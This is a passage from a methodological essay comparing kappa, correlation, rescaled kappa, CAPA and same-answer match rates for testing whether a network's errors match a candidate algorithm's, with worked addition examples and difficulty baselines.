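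Klein and colleagues interpret kappa with a simple model. On each item, the candidate has probability c of copying whether the network was right or wrong. Otherwise, it is right or wrong independently, at a fixed rate of its own. If the two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals c, so a kappa of 0.56 corresponds to a 56% chance of copying on each item.

The proof takes a few lines. The network errs with probability e. When it does, the candidate also errs if it copies, which has probability c, or if it does not copy but happens to err anyway, which has probability (1 − c)e. The share of joint errors is therefore

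s = e[c + (1 − c)e] = e² + c(e − e²).

Substituting this into κ = (s − e²) / (e − e²) gives κ = c. In the first example, the candidate copies about 55.6 of the network's 100 errors. It also gets a tenth of the other 44.4 wrong by chance, or about 4.4, which brings the total to the observed 60.

Nothing is copied in practice, and the copying model spreads the copying evenly over all items, whereas real overlap is usually uneven. For example, a candidate might match the network perfectly on sums with one carry and not at all on sums with two. So a kappa of 0.56 does not mean that the two systems use the same procedure on 56% of the items.

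When the accuracies differ, Klein and colleagues show that kappa is the copied share multiplied by a mismatch factor:

κ = c × f, where f = 2p₁q₁ / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁).

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the *reference*, the system being copied, and p₂ is the overall accuracy of the system that copies. The values of f and c depend on which system is the reference. In the earlier example, the network makes 100 errors and the candidate makes 200, including all of the network's. If the candidate copies the network, f = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69 and c = 0.89, meaning the candidate copies 89% of the network's results and gets all the remaining sums wrong. If the network copies the candidate, f = 0.32 / 0.26 = 1.23 and c = 0.50, so the network copies half of the candidate's results and gets all the remaining sums right. Both descriptions fit the same table and the same kappa of 0.62.

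The factor is exactly 1 if the reference is right on half the items, because p₁ and q₁ are then both ½, the numerator is ½, and the denominator, ½(q₂ + p₂), is also ½. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers who compare several networks with people to choose items that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the copied share, whatever a network's accuracy.

This removes the mismatch factor and makes the scores easier to interpret, but it does not make them comparable, because the accuracy gap still limits the share of the reference's results that a network can copy. A reference with 50% accuracy misses 500 of 1,000 items, while a network with 90% accuracy misses 100. If the network copied more than a fifth of the reference's results, it would make more than 100 errors, so its kappa cannot exceed 0.2. A network with 50% accuracy could reach a kappa of 1.

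A reference at 50% accuracy is a poor choice for accurate networks. Against a reference at 75%, a network at 90% could reach a kappa of 0.5, although the mismatch factor is then 1.25 and kappa no longer equals the copied share. Klein and colleagues generally advise aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and they say the score can be read straightforwardly only when the two accuracies match well. When these recommendations conflict, matching the accuracies is more useful because it removes both the upper limit and the mismatch factor.

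### Other scores from the same table

Statisticians have proposed many other ways to reduce a two-by-two table to one number. Three are worth comparing with kappa: raw agreement, the correlation of errors, and kappa rescaled to its limits.

The correlation of errors, also known as phi (φ), has the same core as kappa but a different denominator:

φ = (s − e₁e₂) / √(p₁q₁p₂q₂).

Rescaled kappa divides a positive kappa by the highest value that the two accuracies allow, and a negative kappa by the absolute value of the lowest. Silveira and Siqueira (2022) report in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* that Cohen himself recommended the correction for positive scores, but that researchers have largely forgotten it. In *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, Safak (2020) worked out the lower limit for any number of categories and extended the correction to negative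 scores.

The next table applies all four scores to six imaginary comparisons on 1,000 items.

| Network errors | Candidate errors | Shared errors | Raw agreement | Correlation | Kappa | Rescaled kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 100 | 500 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1 |
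| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Raw agreement is highest for the two systems that share no errors, because they make so few. Athreya and Malladi calculate that two systems with independent errors and 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regressions over 2,485 pairs of language models in which agreement rose with each model's accuracy. Raw agreement is safe only for ranking candidates of equal accuracy against the same network, because chance agreement is then the same for all of them and kappa would rank them in the same order.

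Some statisticians would nevertheless prefer a measure close to raw agreement. Silveira and Siqueira tested ten coefficients on all 1,028,789 two-by-two tables with up to 68 cases. They concluded that kappa behaves badly when most cases fall into one cell, and recommended Holley and Guilford's G and Gwet's AC1 instead. G is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. For the two independent systems with 95% accuracy, G would be 0.81 and AC1 would be 0.90.

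Those values make no sense for comparing procedures. Every competent method of addition gets most sums right, so joint successes are weak evidence of which method a network uses. The values may be reasonable for two doctors who examine the same patients, since agreement that a patient is healthy is part of what one wants to measure.

**The correlation of errors** is much closer to kappa. Sahu and Demirtas prove that for right/wrong data kappa equals the correlation multiplied by 2√(p₁q₁p₂q₂) / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁). (The final formula in their paper omits the 2, but their derivation includes it.) This factor is never above 1 and equals 1 exactly when the two accuracies are equal, so an investigator who has matched the accuracies can report either measure.

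Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out because earlier work had found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. That is a good reason when there are more than two categories. In an example from Sahu and Demirtas, changing which numbered categories the raters agree on moves the correlation from 0.905 to −0.62, while kappa stays at 0.7. This cannot happen when each item is scored only as right or wrong, and the correlation then reaches 1 only if the two systems' records are identical.

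Unequal accuracies also limit the correlation, but less than they limit kappa. The maximum correlation is 1 / √R, while the maximum kappa is 2 / (1 + R), so a network at 90% and a candidate at 50% can reach a correlation of 0.33 but a kappa of only 0.20. An investigator who ignores these limits will underestimate the overlap with either score. If the candidate makes no errors, the correlation is undefined and kappa is zero. The undefined result is arguably better, because a zero could be mistaken for a finding.

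**Rescaled kappa** removes the limits but creates worse problems. It equals 1 whenever one system's errors all lie among the other's, even if the other system gets nearly everything wrong. In the fourth row, the candidate fails on 900 of 1,000 items and agrees with the network on only 20%, yet it still scores 1. Safak uses the same proportions as an example and interprets them as two raters who "want to agree as much as possible" but have different biases. That interpretation doesn't apply to an algorithm, which has no intention to agree, and a candidate that predicts 800 errors the network doesn't make is wrong about those items.

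The rescaled score is unstable when there are few errors. If the network makes a single error and the candidate fails on a random half of the items, the rescaled score is equally likely to be 1 or −1. In the fifth row, two systems make ten errors each and share none. Unrelated systems would share only 0.1 errors on average, and would share none about nine times in ten. Kappa is correctly near zero, at −0.01, but the rescaled score is −1.

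Even so, rescaled kappa is a legitimate measure of dependence. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, distinguish between measuring whether two events are *equal* and measuring how strongly they *depend* on each other. They illustrate this with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. The correlation between being unvaccinated and dying was only 0.23, because most of the 158 unvaccinated patients survived. Cole's coefficient, which is the same as rescaled kappa for a two-by-two table, was 0.83, because 19 of the 21 patients who died were unvaccinated. Pohle and colleagues recommend Cole's coefficient, or the related Yule's Q, for measuring dependence, and the correlation for measuring equality.

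The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm implies that the algorithm should fail and succeed on the same items as the network, so its extra errors should count against it. Cohen took the same view of raters, writing in a passage that Safak quotes that disagreement forced by different response rates is still disagreement. Kappa is the right score for this claim, provided that the investigator also reports kappa's upper limit.

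It is better to measure dependence if the candidate might be only part of what the network does. Suppose a network applied the no-carry rule and then corrected most of the resulting mistakes. It would fail only on sums that the rule also gets wrong. Kappa would be close to zero, and an investigator who used only kappa would drop a candidate that was partly right. Rescaled kappa would be 1, which would suggest the connection. But it would also be 1 for any other rule that failed on all the sums the network got wrong and more, so this result would only be a reason to examine the no-carry rule more closely.

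All of these scores come from the same four counts. If a paper prints those counts in a two-by-two table, readers can compute every score and work out how high kappa could have been, which they cannot do from kappa alone.

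## Measuring whether the wrong answers are the same

For 147 + 255, the lookahead run gives 302 and the no-carry rule gives 392. Error consistency counts these answers as agreement because both are wrong, even though the first lacks the carry into the hundreds and the second lacks the carry into the tens.

This can distort the score for a whole set of items. Suppose a set contains only two kinds of sums, those without carries and those whose tens digits add up to 9 while the units produce a carry. The no-carry rule and the lookahead variant that never carries when unsure both get all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. Their correct/incorrect records are identical, so kappa is 1, although the two rules never give the same wrong answer.

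Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, writing that two systems that are always wrong, even in different ways, have an error consistency of 1. Strictly, the score is undefined in that case, as it is for two systems that are always right. But it is 1 for two systems that miss the same half of the items, however much their wrong answers differ.

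Wrong answers can also directly show a difference in processing. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of eyes to people and to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, and asked them to choose which of four words described each person's state of mind. People who misjudged a "threatening" face tended to choose "angry", whether the photograph was upright or upside down. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces, but with upside-down ones it chose "scared", the error people were least likely to make.

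### The share of identical wrong answers

*Same-answer agreement* counts two errors as alike only if the wrong answers are identical. The simplest way to measure it uses only the *joint errors*, the items that both systems miss:

match rate = joint errors with identical answers / all joint errors.

In the earlier example of 1,000 sums, the network and the candidate had 60 joint errors. If they gave the same wrong answer to 45 of these, the match rate is 75%.

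The match rate ignores items that only one system misses. If a network and a candidate make 100 errors each, share only one, and give the same wrong answer to it, the match rate is 100%. A report therefore needs to include kappa as well, which measures whether the errors fall on the same items. Another option is to divide the number of matching wrong answers by the number of items that at least one system misses. In the earlier example, this gives 45 / 140, or 32%. This combines both measures in one number, but a low value could mean either that the systems miss different items or that they give different wrong answers to the items they both miss.

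The match rate is unstable when there are few joint errors. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 60 joint errors will usually fall within 13 percentage points of it. With ten joint errors, the margin is about 31 points. Accurate systems produce few joint errors. For example, two systems that are each right on 95% of 1,000 items and err independently will have two or three joint errors. The two runs in the table of ten sums have one joint error, so their match rate had to be either 0% or 100%.

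In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the wrong answers of 38 models. They required each pair of models to have at least 30 questions that one or the other had answered incorrectly. On 90 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 141 of the 703 pairs had fewer than 30.

### CAPA, step by step

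Goel and colleagues proposed a score called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa,

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

but they define both kinds of agreement differently. They designed it for multiple-choice questions, where a language model assigns a probability to each option.

**Observed agreement** is the probability that the two systems would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, you multiply the two systems' probabilities for each option and add up the products. CAPA averages this sum over all questions.

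Suppose 147 + 255 comes with the options 402, 302, 392 and 412. The guessing lookahead rule gives 402 and 302 a probability of 0.5 each. If a network gives 402 a probability of 0.2 and 302 a probability of 0.7, the agreement between the rule and the network on this question is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45.

**Chance agreement** depends on how much probability each system gives to the correct option on average, written p̄₁ and p̄₂. For a system that always puts all its probability on one option, this is simply its accuracy. Two independent systems both choose the correct option with probability p̄₁p̄₂, and both choose a wrong one with probability (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂). Goel and colleagues assume that each system spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With k options there are k − 1 wrong ones, so two wrong answers match with probability 1 / (k − 1), and

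chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1).

If the number of options varies, the average of 1 / (k − 1) over the questions takes its place.

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions and two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. Observed agreement is 0.61. Both models give the correct option a probability of 0.55 on average, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495 = 0.21. Error consistency is 1, because both models give the first option the higher probability on both questions, so both are right on the first and wrong on the second.

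If a procedure involves guessing, even a perfect candidate can have a low CAPA, since two copies of the procedure often guess differently.

### Where CAPA and error consistency diverge

If every system puts all its probability on one option, CAPA depends on only a few quantities. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates, s the share of joint errors and m the match rate. The systems are both right on a share 1 − e₁ − e₂ + s of the items and give the same wrong answer on a share ms. Substituting these into the definition gives

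CAPA = [s(1 + m) − e₁e₂k / (k − 1)] / [e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂k / (k − 1)].

With two options there is only one wrong answer, so m = 1 and k / (k − 1) = 2. The formula becomes 2(s − e₁e₂) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂), which is error consistency.

With four options, the two scores can differ widely. Suppose a network answers ten multiple-choice sums. Six have no carries, and the network and both candidates get them right. The table shows the other four. In each, the options are the correct answer, the two candidates' answers, and the correct answer plus 10.

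| Sum | Correct answer | Network | Lookahead, never carries | No-carry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 302 | 302 | 392 |
| 246 + 155 | 401 | 301 | 301 | 391 |
| 358 + 246 | 604 | 504 | 504 | 594 |
| 429 + 374 | 803 | 793 | 703 | 793 |

The network and both candidates fail on the same four of the ten sums, so error consistency is 1 for both candidates. For CAPA, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² / 3 = 0.413. The network gives the same answer as the lookahead variant on nine sums and as the no-carry rule on seven.

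| Score against the network | Lookahead, never carries | No-carry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Match rate | 75% | 25% |
| CAPA | 0.83 | 0.49 |

CAPA ranks the candidates correctly, but 0.49 seems high for a rule that matched the network's wrong answer on only one of four sums. A candidate that failed on these four sums and never matched the network's answer would still score 0.32, because failing on the same items also raises CAPA. The match rate shows more clearly what the candidate got wrong.

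Like kappa, CAPA gives full addition a score of 0 against any network that makes errors, and its maximum is lower when the two accuracies differ. With four options, a network at 90% accuracy and a candidate at 50% can score at most 0.25. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that, with two options, the same CAPA value can reflect very different underlying error correlations, depending on accuracy.

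### When one wrong option attracts most systems

Goel and colleagues assumed that errors spread evenly across the wrong options because Cohen's original kappa doesn't suit multiple-choice questions. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, but the letters A to D are not real categories, since a test writer can shuffle the options. Still, some wrong options are much more tempting than others.

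*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Match rate if errors spread evenly | 33% | 12.7% |
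| Average match rate observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs above the even-spread rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some of the matches have an obvious source. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on a text-only model related to the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. These two models gave different wrong answers to only about four of the roughly 3,100 Helm questions they both got wrong, which suggests an undisclosed connection.

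Most of the pattern does not depend on such pairs. On Helm, having the same developer raised the match rate by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about five. A 60% match rate on four-option questions is therefore ordinary for two language models with no known shared procedure, so the same rate between a network and a candidate algorithm would, on its own, be weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

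Newer models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Figures for groups of models need a different chance level from figures for pairs. *ADAGE* (2026), which tests analogical reasoning with four-option questions, reports the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Over 14 models, this share averaged 65.2% in Arabic, 61.6% in Japanese and 52.7% in Amharic. The paper compares these figures with 33%, the share if wrong answers were spread evenly, but random choice nearly always produces a higher share. If five models fail and choose among the three wrong options at random, the most popular one gets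 56% of their answers on average, and if ten fail, it gets 49%. The Amharic figure may therefore be due to chance alone. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculated what random choice would produce for each question separately, and found that the errors of 17 models on hard finance questions were far more concentrated than that.

### Why systems pick the same wrong option

Systems sometimes choose a wrong option because a common faulty procedure produces it. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of pupils' answers, includes the question ½ + ⅓ with ⅖ among the options. Pupils get ⅖ by adding the numerators and the denominators separately, whereas another wrong option, ⅕, has no such obvious origin. If two systems both choose ⅖, that is some evidence that they share the faulty rule.

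Systems can also share wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with procedure. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that when models err, they tend to choose popular options, as measured by views of the matching Wikipedia pages. Manrique and colleagues found that models favored a specific, plausible option over correct answers such as "both" or "none of the above". Faulty questions can produce shared errors too. If the answer key is wrong, every system that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake.

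Models may also prefer a particular letter. Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, chose option D in 89.6% of cases on the ADAGE questions. Two models that favored D this strongly would give the same wrong answer to nearly all the questions they both missed, even if neither used the content of the questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that letter preference was the largest source of shared error patterns after overall skill, though this result depended mainly on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali identified the preference by rotating the options and finding that the pattern followed the letter instead of the answer.

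Reordering the options can also change which wrong answer a system gives. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a system called Jev got about 28% more questions wrong at least once when the options were reordered, but it gave nearly twice as many distinct wrong answers. A match rate from a single ordering may therefore partly reflect that ordering, so investigators should repeat multiple-choice items with the options rearranged.

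Attractive wrong options raise CAPA even when two systems err independently. Suppose one wrong option draws 80% of all wrong answers and the other two draw 10% each. Two independent wrong answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, twice the one third that CAPA assumes. The score should be 0 for independent systems, but it comes out higher:

| Accuracy of both systems | CAPA with independent errors |
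|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.21 |

The even-spread assumption matters little when both systems are accurate, because they are rarely both wrong on the same question, but it matters much more on hard questions. The match rate is 66% in all three rows, so comparing it with 33% would be misleading at any accuracy.

Models' errors do not always concentrate on one wrong option. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, marked one wrong option per puzzle as a likely trap but found no evidence that models preferred it, and wrong answers were spread roughly evenly. An investigator therefore has to check the spread on the items used. Tieman and Markou do this by estimating the chance of a match on each question from the answers of all the other models.

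### Open answers and what a match is worth

A network that isn't given options can answer 147 + 255 with any number. It can therefore give the answer its procedure produces, even if no test writer thought to include it, and accidental matches are usually rarer.

How often two systems' wrong answers match by chance depends on the mistakes the systems tend to make. If wrong answers were spread evenly over all three-digit numbers, two of them would match about once in 900 cases. If each system instead got one random digit wrong, 147 + 255 would have 26 possible wrong answers, and two systems would match once in 26 cases. But if each system added one carry too many or too few into the tens or hundreds, the only possible wrong answers would be 302, 392, 412 and 502. Two systems making these mistakes at random would match a quarter of the time, almost as often as on a four-option question.

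If a network answers 302, this is good evidence for the lookahead rule over random single-digit slips, but weaker evidence for it over another procedure that mishandles carries. Longer problems can be more informative. On 15300 − 9522, a match would narrow the 26 faulty procedures that Brown and colleagues listed to one or two.

For open answers, Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities and sets the chance of matching wrong answers to zero. Observed agreement is then the share of items with identical answers, right or wrong, and chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies. (Tieman and Markou describe CAPA as undefined for numerical answers, which is true only of the multiple-choice formula.)

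In the example of 1,000 sums, both systems are right on 860 and give the same wrong answer on 45, so observed agreement is 0.905. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the score is (0.905 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.50. It would be 0.58 if all 60 joint errors matched and 0.26 if none did. As with the multiple-choice version, a positive score does not guarantee that any wrong answers match.

### Near misses and unreadable answers

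Before comparing open-ended answers, the investigator must decide when two count as the same. Differences in format are easy to handle, because "402", "402.0" and "four hundred and two" should all count as 402. Rounding is harder. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on everyday calculations and attributed 34.7% of their errors to precision or rounding and 33.4% to faulty calculation. In such a task, the choice of rounding tolerance can affect about a third of the errors.

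The tolerance must be smaller than the gaps between the candidates' predictions, and whole-number addition needs none. A 5% tolerance would count 392 as a correct answer to 147 + 255 and hide the no-carry rule's mistake, even though it would be reasonable for many practical calculations.

A wrong answer should not get partial credit for being numerically close. The answer 392 is 10 away from 402 and 302 is 100 away, but each can result from a single missing carry. If a candidate predicts only part of the answer, it is better to compare that part separately. For example, 312 does not match the lookahead rule's answer of 302, but its first digit, 3, is the one the rule predicts when it leaves out the carry. The investigator should choose such partial comparisons before looking at the network's answers, because otherwise it is easy to find some digit that matches.

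Some outputs contain no readable answer, perhaps because the network refused or ran out of space. Lin and colleagues count these as wrong, while Tieman and Markou track them separately. Counting them as wrong is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it can inflate the match rate if the scoring program stores every unreadable output under the same label. Suppose two networks get the same 60 items wrong. On ten of these items neither gives a readable answer, and on 25 of the other 50 they give identical answers. The match rate is 58% if two unreadable outputs count as a match, 42% if they count as different, and 50% if the investigator leaves those ten items out.

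Two unreadable outputs should never count as the same wrong answer. A candidate program always produces an answer, so an unreadable output from the network cannot match it. If ten of 60 joint errors are unreadable and 45 match the candidate, the match rate is 75% with the unreadable outputs and 90% without them. Leaving them out can make a candidate look better than it is, especially if the network tends to produce unreadable outputs on the items where the candidate is least accurate. The investigator should report the number of unreadable outputs and give the match rate both ways. The difference will often be small. In the ORCA tests, refusals and incomplete answers together made up about 2% of errors.

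## Setting a baseline and a ceiling for the score

Suppose a network's kappa with a candidate algorithm is 0.20. Two systems that share no procedure can score this high if they tend to fail on the same hard items. A network that runs the lookahead rule but also makes some random slips may score only slightly higher. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the kappa expected from a wrong candidate, and a ceiling, which is the kappa expected from the right one.

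### Kappa as a covariance

The baseline and the ceiling come from the same formula. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that the network and the candidate, respectively, fail on item i. Their averages over all items, p̄ and q̄, are the two error rates. If the two systems fail independently on any given item, both fail on it with probability pᵢqᵢ, so the expected share of joint errors is the average of pᵢqᵢ. This average equals p̄q̄ + Cov(p, q), where Cov(p, q) is the *covariance* of pᵢ and qᵢ across items. It is positive when the items that are harder for one system tend to be harder for the other.

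Putting this share into the formula for kappa gives

expected κ = 2Cov(p, q) / [p̄(1 − q̄) + q̄(1 − p̄)].

With few items, the average kappa differs slightly from this because kappa is a ratio. In the table of ten sums, the lookahead rule and the no-carry rule each have an error rate of 0.3, and the average of pᵢqᵢ is 0.05. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.04, which gives −0.19, as before.

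Suppose there are 1,000 items, half easy and half hard. Two systems each fail on an easy item with probability 0.02 and on a hard one with probability 0.38, and their errors are independent given an item's difficulty.

| | Errors by each system | Shared errors | Shared errors expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hard half | 190 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 0 |
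| All items | 200 | 72.4 | 40 | 0.20 |

Within each half, the systems share exactly as many errors as chance predicts. Over the whole set, they share 32.4 more than predicted, because the chance calculation treats all the items as equally hard. The formula gives the same result, with a covariance of 0.18² = 0.0324 and a score of (2 × 0.0324) / 0.32 = 0.20.

When both systems have the same error probabilities, the formula reduces to Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)], where Var is the variance. This is 0 if all items are equally hard and 1 if each item is either certain to be answered correctly or certain to be answered incorrectly. Difficulty alone can therefore produce any kappa from 0 to 1. Athreya and Malladi call error consistency a "difficulty-alignment" measure.

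Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than independence allows. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. The difficulty of an input is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it, and two independently chosen programs both fail on a random input with probability

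(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

In a small worked example, a program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Most of that kappa comes from a single input that makes up 99% of all use and that no program gets wrong. Without that input, kappa for the same programs is only 0.14.

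Difficulty can also make kappa negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other.

### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained variants of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, changing the architecture, training method, starting values or order of the images, and tested them on 50,000 photographs. They also tested 11 published models chosen to be as different as possible.

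| Share of images | 13 ResNet-18 variants | 11 very different models |
|---|---|---|
| "Trivial": all models right | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| "Impossible": all models wrong | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| In between | 37.5% | 42.5% |

*For the 11 models, the first two rows allow one exception per image.*

The 13 ResNet-18 variants were right about 69% of the time. If they had erred independently on equally hard images, all 13 would have been right on only 0.8% of them. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. When they removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa fell sharply, often almost to zero. They concluded that the images' uneven difficulty had caused the agreement and hidden real differences between the networks.

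Meding and colleagues used the networks' own answers to decide which images to remove. They argue that the fall in kappa is "not trivially caused" by the removal, because two networks could still agree or disagree on the images that remain. They are right that the removal does not force kappa to zero, but it does force kappa down. Kappa equals 1 minus the number of disagreements divided by the number expected by chance. Removing images on which all the networks agree leaves the number of disagreements unchanged and reduces the number expected by chance, so kappa has to fall for every pair of networks that ever disagrees.

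The published figures are enough to calculate how far kappa falls. Two networks that are each right on 69% of the images and have a kappa of 0.7 agree on about 87% of them. They agree on all of the 62.5% that Meding and colleagues removed, so all their disagreements, about 13% of the full set, are in the remaining 37.5%. On those images they agree only 66% of the time. Chance agreement there is 51%, so kappa is about 0.31. A pair that started with a kappa of 0.57 would end up at zero. The fall therefore follows arithmetically from the shares in the table and adds no evidence about its cause.

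The same drop would occur if all the networks shared a procedure. Suppose 13 networks all run the same faulty rule, which fails on half of the items, and each network departs from the rule's result on a random 5% of items. Any two networks then have a kappa of 0.81. Removing the items on which all 13 agree lowers kappa to 0.61, and also removing those on which only one network differs lowers it to about 0.4. With only three networks, removing the unanimous items would lower kappa to −0.33, because on every remaining item two networks agree and the third differs, so only one pair in three agrees.

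Selecting the items with one group of networks and comparing two others avoids the selection effect. Two new networks running the faulty rule would still have a kappa of 0.81 on the remaining items, and any fall in kappa for a new pair would reflect how often such networks fail on those items. The removal experiment by Meding and colleagues cannot establish that difficulty accounts for much of the agreement on ImageNet. They may well be right, though, since nine people who saw one trivial and one impossible image side by side could tell which was which 81% of the time.

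### Taking difficulty out of the score

**Comparing within levels of difficulty** is the most direct correction. The investigator sorts the items into levels, calculates chance agreement separately for each, and averages the results, weighting each level by its number of items. This average replaces the overall chance agreement in the formula for kappa. In the example with easy and hard halves, kappa drops from 0.20 to the correct value of 0.

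The network under test should not help determine the difficulty levels. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures an item's difficulty for one model by how many of the *other* models get it right. With only four models, the score can take just four values. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) splits eight reference models into two groups of four to see whether both groups rank the problems similarly. This check is useful because a different choice of reference models could change the ranking.

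Asking models to rate an item's difficulty works less well. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models' difficulty ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.31 with their errors. Adjusting for the ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variation in errors between items, and sometimes none. One model put all 250 items in the two easiest levels.

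Much of the problem remains when items are sorted poorly. If one item in five in the example is put in the wrong half, the corrected kappa is still 0.14. An investigator who trusted the levels would mistake this for evidence of a shared procedure.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) avoids fixed levels by using item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses these to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. Question difficulty accounted for much of the models' apparent excess agreement, so how alike models seem depends on what the researcher assumes independent models would do. For a candidate algorithm, the predicted error probabilities can be used in the covariance formula to calculate a baseline.

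**Shuffling errors within levels** gives the range of scores that difficulty could produce, as well as the average. The program keeps the number of errors the candidate makes in each level but assigns those errors to random items in that level. It then computes kappa between the shuffled errors and the network's errors, and repeats both steps a few thousand times.

In the earlier example, a network and a candidate each got 100 of 1,000 sums wrong and shared 60 errors, for a kappa of 0.56. Suppose 90 of each system's errors fall among the 500 harder sums and 10 among the 500 easier ones. Shuffling the errors within each group would give 16.4 shared errors on average, so the baseline kappa is (16.4 − 10) / 90 = 0.07. About 95% of the shuffles would give between 10 and 23 shared errors, or a kappa of at most 0.14, so the difference in difficulty between the two groups cannot account for the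 observed 0.56.

**Unrelated control procedures** need no difficulty levels. The investigator scores the network against procedures that it almost certainly does not use but that fail on plausibly hard items. For the lookahead rule, a suitable control is full addition that drops each carry with 5% probability. On random sums, the expected kappa between this control and the lookahead rule is almost exactly zero. Sums whose tens digits add up to 9 average 0.90 carries and other sums average 0.95, so the first group is not harder for the control. The number of carries therefore does not explain why a network would score well above zero with the lookahead rule.

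Controls also reveal mistakes in the analysis. A control that guesses whenever the *units* digits add up to 9 would fail as often as the lookahead rule, but on unrelated sums. If it matched the network's errors as well as the lookahead rule did, something would be wrong with the items or the code.

### A baseline from other models' answers

Same-answer agreement needs a baseline of its own, which Tieman and Markou estimate question by question. They asked their 38 models each question five times and, for each pair, considered every pairing of answers in which at least one was wrong. Their raw score is the share of these pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer. The expected share for unconnected models is

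[e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)] × h,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. The first part is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The second, h, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou calculate it for each question from the wrong answers of the other 36 models and then average it. They correct the raw score for this expectation in the same way as kappa.

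The method also applies to candidate algorithms. If the lookahead rule answers 302 to 147 + 255, and 40% of other networks' wrong answers to that sum are also 302, then a network that gets the sum wrong for unrelated reasons will match the rule about 40% of the time.

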